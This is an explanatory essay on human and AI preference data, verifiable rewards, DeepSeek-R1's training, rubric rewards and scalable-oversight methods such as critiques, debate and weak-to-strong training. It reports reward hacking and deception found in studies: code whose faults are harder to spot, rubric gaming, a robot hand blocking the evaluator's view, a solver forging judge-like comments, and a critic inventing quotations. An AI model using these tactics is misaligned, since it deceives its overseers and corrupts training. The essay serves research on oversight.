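Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has a lot of noise but little bias, and that the reverse is true of AI preference data. Collecting more data reduces noise but not bias. For example, a majority of five raters who are each right 75% of the time is right 90% of the time if their errors are independent. An AI judge that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than any one of those raters, but if it always makes the same errors, asking it five times still gives 80%.

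There is good evidence that AI judges are biased. Lambert notes that models prefer their own answers to those of other models. AI judges also missed fixes made in response to users' complaints, apparently because they gave too much weight to style. AI judgements are also noisy. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the answers could change which one the judge chose, especially when the judge was a small model. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* lists instability and sensitivity to the wording of the criteria among the common faults of AI judges.

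The claim that human data has little bias is weaker. Raters as a group have favoured long, confident and agreeable answers, and Anthropic's early workers favoured evasive ones. Some apparent noise is also real disagreement, as a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, argued. An AI judge that always gives the same verdict removes that disagreement along with the mistakes. A safer claim is that people make partly different mistakes, while copies of one AI judge tend to make the same ones.

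A few human judgements can reveal some of an AI judge's bias. Liu, Shi and Sun describe 2026 research on combining many biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs, while people pick it in 60% of a random sample of 200 of those pairs. The AI judge then favours longer answers by about 10 percentage points more than people do, and the developer can correct for this. With a sample of only 200, however, the 60% could easily be wrong by 7 points either way. The developer also has to suspect a bias towards length before checking for it.

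Lambert reports that AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference data, academic studies find that AI labels do about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. He knows of no study that has established the best balance of human and AI data across a wide range of tasks.

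### Rewards from automatic checks

Verifiable rewards replace the judge's opinion with a test. For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with a recorded one. For code, it runs the program on prepared inputs. GRPO then compares several attempts at the same problem. The version that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

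advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, and the model's four answers are 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training makes the whole correct attempt more likely, including any bad step that did not affect the result.

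| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | No signal | No signal |

A rare success therefore gets the strongest push.

People still choose the problem, record its answer and write the rule for comparing each attempt with that answer, even though nobody judges the attempts themselves. If the recorded answer were 398 by mistake, the second attempt would get the 1.73, and training would discourage the correct one. Weak tests do similar damage in programming. When Wen and colleagues used only the two easiest tests to reward a model's programs, the model learned to write code whose faults were harder for people to find.

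### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this method directly to DeepSeek's base model, without supervised fine-tuning. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Training took 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Having people judge these attempts at $1 each would have cost over $5 million.

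The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, surpassing the average human competitor. Its answers grew longer, and it began rechecking its work and trying other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did not hold the policy near its starting point. This would be risky with a learned reward model, which becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change, whereas a recorded answer to a mathematics problem stays correct however the policy reaches it.

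R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was limited at writing and general questions. The team added human and preference data in several stages to produce the full R1 model. The 800,000 figure in the table comes from *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later expanded to cover R1.

| Stage | Method | Data or reward |
|---|---|---|
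| 1 | SFT | Thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning | Automatic checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language |
| 3 | SFT | About 800,000 examples, including the model's own best answers and non-reasoning tasks |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning | Automatic checks, plus reward models for helpfulness and safety |

Guo and colleagues trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons made by an AI judge, the company's earlier model DeepSeek-V3. The judge compared each pair of answers four times in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. They trained the reward model for safety on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. They used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model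 to exploit them. For tasks without a reliable check, they also used human annotation to create training examples.

The final stage raised the AIME mathematics score only slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%. Win rates on two benchmarks with AI judges rose much more, from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard. These gains may overstate the improvement for users. DeepSeek-V3 had made the training comparisons with a prompt in Arena-Hard's format, so the model was partly trained to score well with the kind of judge that later tested it.

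Teaching the model to reason readably lowered its accuracy at first. After the first stage, the model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME. The researchers attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning in the second stage raised the score to 74.0%, and later training recovered the rest.

### What do the checks teach?

Some experiments suggest that training with automatic checks mostly draws out abilities the model already had. Yu and colleagues describe one in which training on a single problem worked about as well as training on 7,500. In another, rewards unrelated to correctness still improved some models' mathematics. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues attribute R1's success partly to its pretraining. The people who wrote that text contributed to the result,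 even though nobody graded the model's attempts.

Correct checks still matter, since the meaningless rewards helped only certain models. Yu and colleagues also describe methods that use no recorded answers and instead reward whichever answer the model gives most often. These methods can make a model more consistent, but they cannot correct a mistake it usually makes. For example, if three of four attempts at 17 × 24 came to 398, such a method would reward those three and give the correct answer, 408, an advantage of −1.73.

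By 2026, published recipes commonly combined automatic checks with a final stage of RLHF. Many also used distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output. Lambert describes a form in which the student model writes an answer and a teacher model assesses every token:

advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or 0.69. The student gets feedback on each token instead of one mark for the whole answer. Developers can train separate teachers for mathematics, programming and other subjects, then combine their abilities in one student. The method needs no new human judgements, but the student also learns the mistakes the teachers learned in training.

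### Turning criteria into a score

Many questions have no single correct answer, but a good answer still needs certain features. Rubrics turn those features into a reward. An expert or an AI model writes the criteria for a prompt, and an AI judge decides which of them each answer meets. In one common format, essential points have the largest weights and known pitfalls have negative ones.

For example, a parent might ask a chatbot what to do about a two-month-old baby's fever. The table shows a made-up rubric and two possible answers.

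| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a temperature of 38°C or more at this age needs urgent medical care | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists other warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 3 | No | Yes |
| Uses calm, plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a dose of medicine without asking the baby's weight | −2 | No | Yes |
| Total, divided by the 9 points available | | 0.67 | 0.22 |

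GRPO can use these scores in the same way it uses the results of a mathematics check. The expert writes the criteria once, and the AI judge can apply them to any number of answers.

Developers have used rubrics to train models to follow instructions, carry out long research tasks and produce long-form writing. Lambert considers it established that reinforcement learning with "rubrics as rewards" meaningfully improves models in areas such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Because writing a rubric for every prompt is expensive, developers often have an AI model write them. Lambert reprints one set of instructions for writing 7 to 20 criteria for a science question, using an ideal answer as a guide. People can then supply ideal answers instead of criteria, but an error in the ideal answer may carry over into the rubric.

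### How can a model game a rubric?

A policy can raise its score by meeting the easy criteria and ignoring the difficult ones. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the parent, and none mentions urgent care. Two list other warning signs in calm language and score 4/9. The other two use calm language but list no warning signs, and score 1/9. GRPO gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as it would if two answers were right and two wrong. Training then makes answers like the first two more likely, even though they leave out urgent care, the most important fact.

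Under the science instructions, an answer that omits an essential point is invalid, but adding up weights doesn't enforce this. A developer could give a score of zero to any answer that misses an essential point. The four answers would then have equal scores, so the model would learn nothing from them, which is better than learning the wrong thing.

Rubrics can also leave out part of the request. In another example from Lambert, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric has ten criteria, including different cultures, historical significance and a sense of intrigue, but none requires the artefacts to be obscure, so a model could get full marks for five famous objects. Only one criterion, in the lower-priority group, covers accuracy, so a model might lose few marks for inventing details that sound intriguing.

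Adding criteria to a rubric can close particular gaps, but it also encourages long answers that touch on every point. The AI judge also makes errors, because it has to decide whether an answer "conveys a sense of intrigue". That criterion is labelled a hard rule, like the requirement for exactly five artefacts, but only the number of artefacts is easy to check. Someone still has to read the trained model's answers to find what the rubric doesn't measure.

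### Will experience overtake human data?

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience". In Yu and colleagues' summary, Silver and Sutton think models should rely less on human supervision and improve through their own experience. A model might learn from whether its program runs or its proof is valid, without imitating or pleasing a person.

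R1-Zero supports this view because it learned to solve hard problems without examples of how to do so. Guo and colleagues argue that imitating human reasoning limits a model to human methods. Learning from experience also avoids two limits of human judgements, since a model can generate as many attempts as the developer can afford to run, and the feedback always concerns its current behaviour.

The other two limits, reliability and coverage, then depend on the tasks and the checks. Guo and colleagues write that success depends on hard questions, a reliable way to verify answers, and enough computing power, with no need for large-scale human annotation. Producing the questions and the means of verification often takes skilled human work. Mercor's lawyers and bankers, for instance, invented a company and its documents as a setting for a model to train in.

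This work provides more training signal than rating does, because one problem with a recorded answer can be used to score thousands of attempts, while a comparison covers only two answers. But once a model solves a problem every time, GRPO gets no signal from it, and experts have to find a harder one. AI models can also do some of this work. Yu and colleagues describe systems that identify a model's weaknesses and generate new problems to target them. This works best when a program can check the answers to the new problems.

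Some of the experience a model could learn from is slow to collect. DeepSeek made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because each attempt took so long to test, and R1 improved little on its predecessor on those tasks. Experience can also consist of people's reactions, as when Cursor trains its model on whether programmers keep the edits it makes. The model then learns from its environment and from human feedback at the same time.

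The argument for replacing people is strongest where the outcome shows whether the model succeeded, as with a proof. It is weaker for advice. If someone asks whether to quit a job, a developer could wait a year and record the person's income, health and satisfaction, but someone would still have to decide how much each should count.

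## What can people contribute when they cannot judge the work?

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens only files inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". Suppose a rater tests it with one file inside the folder and one elsewhere. The function opens the first and refuses the second, so the rater approves the code. But "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function opens a file it should have blocked.

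This function is only a few lines long. In a change to thousands of lines, the rater would also have to work out which lines to check. The contractors in this OpenAI study had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they still caught far fewer planted bugs than AI models did.

A majority vote doesn't help when most raters miss a flaw. But if three raters each have an independent 27% chance of finding it, there is a 61% chance that at least one will, and that rater could show it to the others. So when flaws are hard to spot, a rater's explanation of what is wrong can be more useful than a vote.

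### Which faults can better data repair?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tractable problems, which developers could address within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which require another method or additional safeguards. Evaluators' mistakes due to haste, inattention or missing information are tractable. In one experiment, a robot hand that people judged from flat images learned to block their view of an object instead of reaching for it. A second camera angle might have revealed this.

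Human supervision has two fundamental problems. People judge some work badly even with full information and plenty of time, and a model can learn to exploit whatever they fail to notice.

Casper and colleagues call the boundary between fixable and fundamental problems soft. In the file check, a security specialist could spot the flaw, so hiring one would fix the data. The problem would become fundamental if no available specialist could find the flaw. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise work they could not judge reliably unaided, and many of these methods use AI models as assistants.

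### Showing raters an AI model's criticisms

The simplest form of help is a list of possible faults. This assumes that checking a claimed fault is easier than finding one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this assumption at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They gave people a passage of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens and a short summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to write down every fault they could find in the summary. Half the time, people also saw eight model-written criticisms, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted to mislead the reader.

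| Result | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The person who wrote each misleading summary decided which criticisms were valid. By that standard, people did not accept many more bad criticisms when they had help. But even with help they missed more than half of the planted flaws, and the passages were short enough for them to check a criticism against the text.

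A model can also detect that an answer is poor without being able to explain why, in which case it gives the rater little help. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but they saw no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them.

OpenAI extended the idea to programming with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs and described each one, which gave the researchers known bugs to check the criticisms against. The contractors then ranked several criticisms of the same program, and the team trained CriticGPT on these rankings with a reward model and PPO. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human-written ones 63% of the time.

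But CriticGPT also reported many bugs that did not exist and flagged trivial problems, both more often than people did. Contractors who started from its list and added or deleted comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than contractors working without help.

False alarms matter for training data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 80 of them, along with 180 of the 900 good programs.

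| How the rater works | Bugs missed | Good programs rejected | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help, finding 30 bugs | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Believing every warning | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Checking warnings and dismissing three quarters of the false ones | 20 | 45 | 65 |

Believing the critic nearly triples the number of wrong labels. Checking its warnings reduces the total slightly compared with working without help. The benefit may be much larger if missing a bug does more harm than rejecting a good program.

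McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who reviewed the answer with its criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a criticism, a second person gave a similarly low rating in only 6% of cases. Part of this difference may reflect which answers CriticGPT flagged rather than the effect of its criticisms, and the data had no planted errors that could be used to check whether the lower ratings were right.

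### Letting two models argue

When a critic lists faults, the rater still has to decide whether the critic is right. In debate, two models defend opposing answers and a less informed judge picks the winner, so each model has a reason to expose the other's errors. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. One copy of GPT-4-Turbo defended the right answer and another defended a plausible wrong one, in three rounds of up to 150 words each. Both could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which defended the right answer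 half the time and the wrong one the other half.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In earlier work, people who had access to the stories scored 89% on a wider set of these questions, so debate recovered most of the benefit of reading the story. The human judges were selected through training and test phases, which 21 of 30 recruits passed. When they got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

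The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. When the judge was an AI, this raised its accuracy in debates but lowered it when there was only a single adviser. The single adviser became especially good at defending wrong answers, whereas in a debate the opponent became more skilful too.

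Khan and colleagues doubt that the result would hold without verified quotations, because a debater could invent a version of the story that made its answer right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without verified quotations in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

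Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply roughly 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the 9-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but having people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

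Other evidence also favours debate, but with smaller effects than in the story experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports the assumption about lying, since models argued more persuasively for positions they held. This helps the judge only when the model's belief is correct.

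### When the judge defers to a wrong model

Over-reliance is clearest with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues found that people did badly when the adviser defended the wrong answer, mostly because they failed to get it to reveal the important quotations. The average of 78% does not show this, because it combines questions on which the adviser helped people with questions on which it misled them.

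One objection to this comparison is that a real adviser would not argue for the wrong answer half the time. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a person who always agrees with it is also right 90% of the time. That is better than the 88% from debate, but the person adds no information. Training on those labels would reward the adviser's mistakes along with its correct answers, so high accuracy does not prove that people are providing any supervision.

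In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution, and a critic decides for itself whether to agree instead of being assigned a position. A weaker AI model then judges whether the solution is right or wrong. Adding the critic clearly improved these judgments in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and after hearing from the critic, the judge checked the work much less often and treated the critic's opinion as evidence.

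No people took part, but a developer could check for the same behaviour in raters by mixing some false criticisms with the real ones. A rater who accepts most of the false ones is relaying the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, so a rater may not need to read a long exchange.

### Can a student outgrow its teacher?

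In another approach, weak-to-strong training, developers expect the supervisor to make mistakes. They train a strong model on the weaker supervisor's labels and hope that it learns the intended task without copying the errors. In experiments, a smaller model usually stands in for the human supervisor. According to Elasky and colleagues, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) showed that weak supervision can draw out a strong model's abilities.

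A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose four similar answers all deserve a score of 10, but the teacher gives them 8, 12, 11 and 9. The student gives similar answers the same score, and the one that best fits these labels is their average, 10. The teacher's average squared error is 2.5 and the student's is zero. If the teacher also adds 2 points to every score, its scores are 10, 14, 13 and 11, and the student learns 12. The teacher's average squared error is then 6.5 and the student's is 4.

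In both cases the student improves on the teacher by 2.5, which is also the average squared difference between their scores. Similarly, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for another measure of error and under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. The paper also warns against training for too long. A student that memorises all four labels agrees with the teacher exactly, so it does no better than the teacher.

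The 2-point bias remains, as raters' shared biases do in ordinary RLHF. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a classifier that estimates whether the strong model already knows an answer, so that training doesn't have to rely on weak labels for every question. A classifier trained on one set of science questions also worked to some degree on other subjects, including mathematics. The classifier would still need to recognise when the strong model is confident but wrong.

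### Using what each expert can rule out

People may also know that an answer is wrong without knowing which answer is right. A heart specialist might rule out heart disease as the cause of a patient's symptoms but be unable to choose between the remaining diagnoses. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements, called complementary labels, on tasks that no single expert can handle.

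In the simplest case, each question has K possible answers, and experts rule out one of the wrong answers at random. If the model chooses the ruled-out answer in a share q of cases, its accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

For example, a model that is right on 70% of four-option questions is wrong on 30%. The ruled-out option is one of three wrong ones, so it matches the model's choice on a third of those, or 10% of all questions. The formula then gives 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%, without anyone needing to know the correct answers.

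These labels contain less information than full answers, so in this example a developer would need nearly four times as many to estimate the accuracy equally precisely. The paper therefore also combines many complementary labels with a few ordinary ones. The simple formula fails if experts tend to rule out the most obviously wrong option, because the model will rarely choose that one and its accuracy will look too high.

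### Does better judgement train a better model?

Most of these experiments measured only the judgements. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but said testing this would be too expensive. They also noted that the assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones that affect every rater it helps.

| Study | Who judged | What the researchers trained on the judgements |
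|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | People with AI criticisms | Nothing |
| McAleese and colleagues | People with CriticGPT | Nothing |
| Khan and colleagues | People and AI models, with debate | Nothing |
| Carro and colleagues | People and AI models, with debate | Nothing |
| Skywork AI's reward model, 2025 | People with search engines and AI assistants | A reward model |
| Kenton and colleagues | An AI model, with debate | The model that wrote the answers |

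Skywork's experiment comes closest to the missing test, because the reward model improved much more when the people checking comparisons had AI assistants and search engines. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the assistants from that of the search engines, and the team did not compare policies trained with labels made with and without these tools.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the outcome of debates, but with no people involved. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition-style mathematics problems and criticised the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

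| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the automatic check. The larger benefit came later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one as the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that appeared to come from the judge. This stability matters because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training. However, the debate version also used a learning rate a quarter as high, so slower training may partly explain why the solver took longer to exploit the judge.

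The critic also learned tricks for swaying the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because training rewarded it for winning. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, and they do not know whether the benefits extend to questions without a checkable answer.

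### As the gap grows

All these methods help a supervisor who is somewhat weaker than the model, but the gap in ability may keep growing. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) treat supervision as a contest and rate both sides with Elo scores, which are used in chess to predict who will win. They studied four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. According to Elasky and colleagues, supervision succeeded most often in debate for a given gap in ability, but in every game it succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

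One response is to supervise in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a single large step works 50% of the time. Five smaller steps that each work 95% of the time all succeed 77% of the time, but twenty steps at 98% all succeed only 67% of the time. Engels and colleagues use a mathematical model to calculate the best number of steps, which depends on how quickly the success rate falls as the gap in ability widens. If people supervised only the first model in such a chain, every later step would depend on how well they had judged that model.
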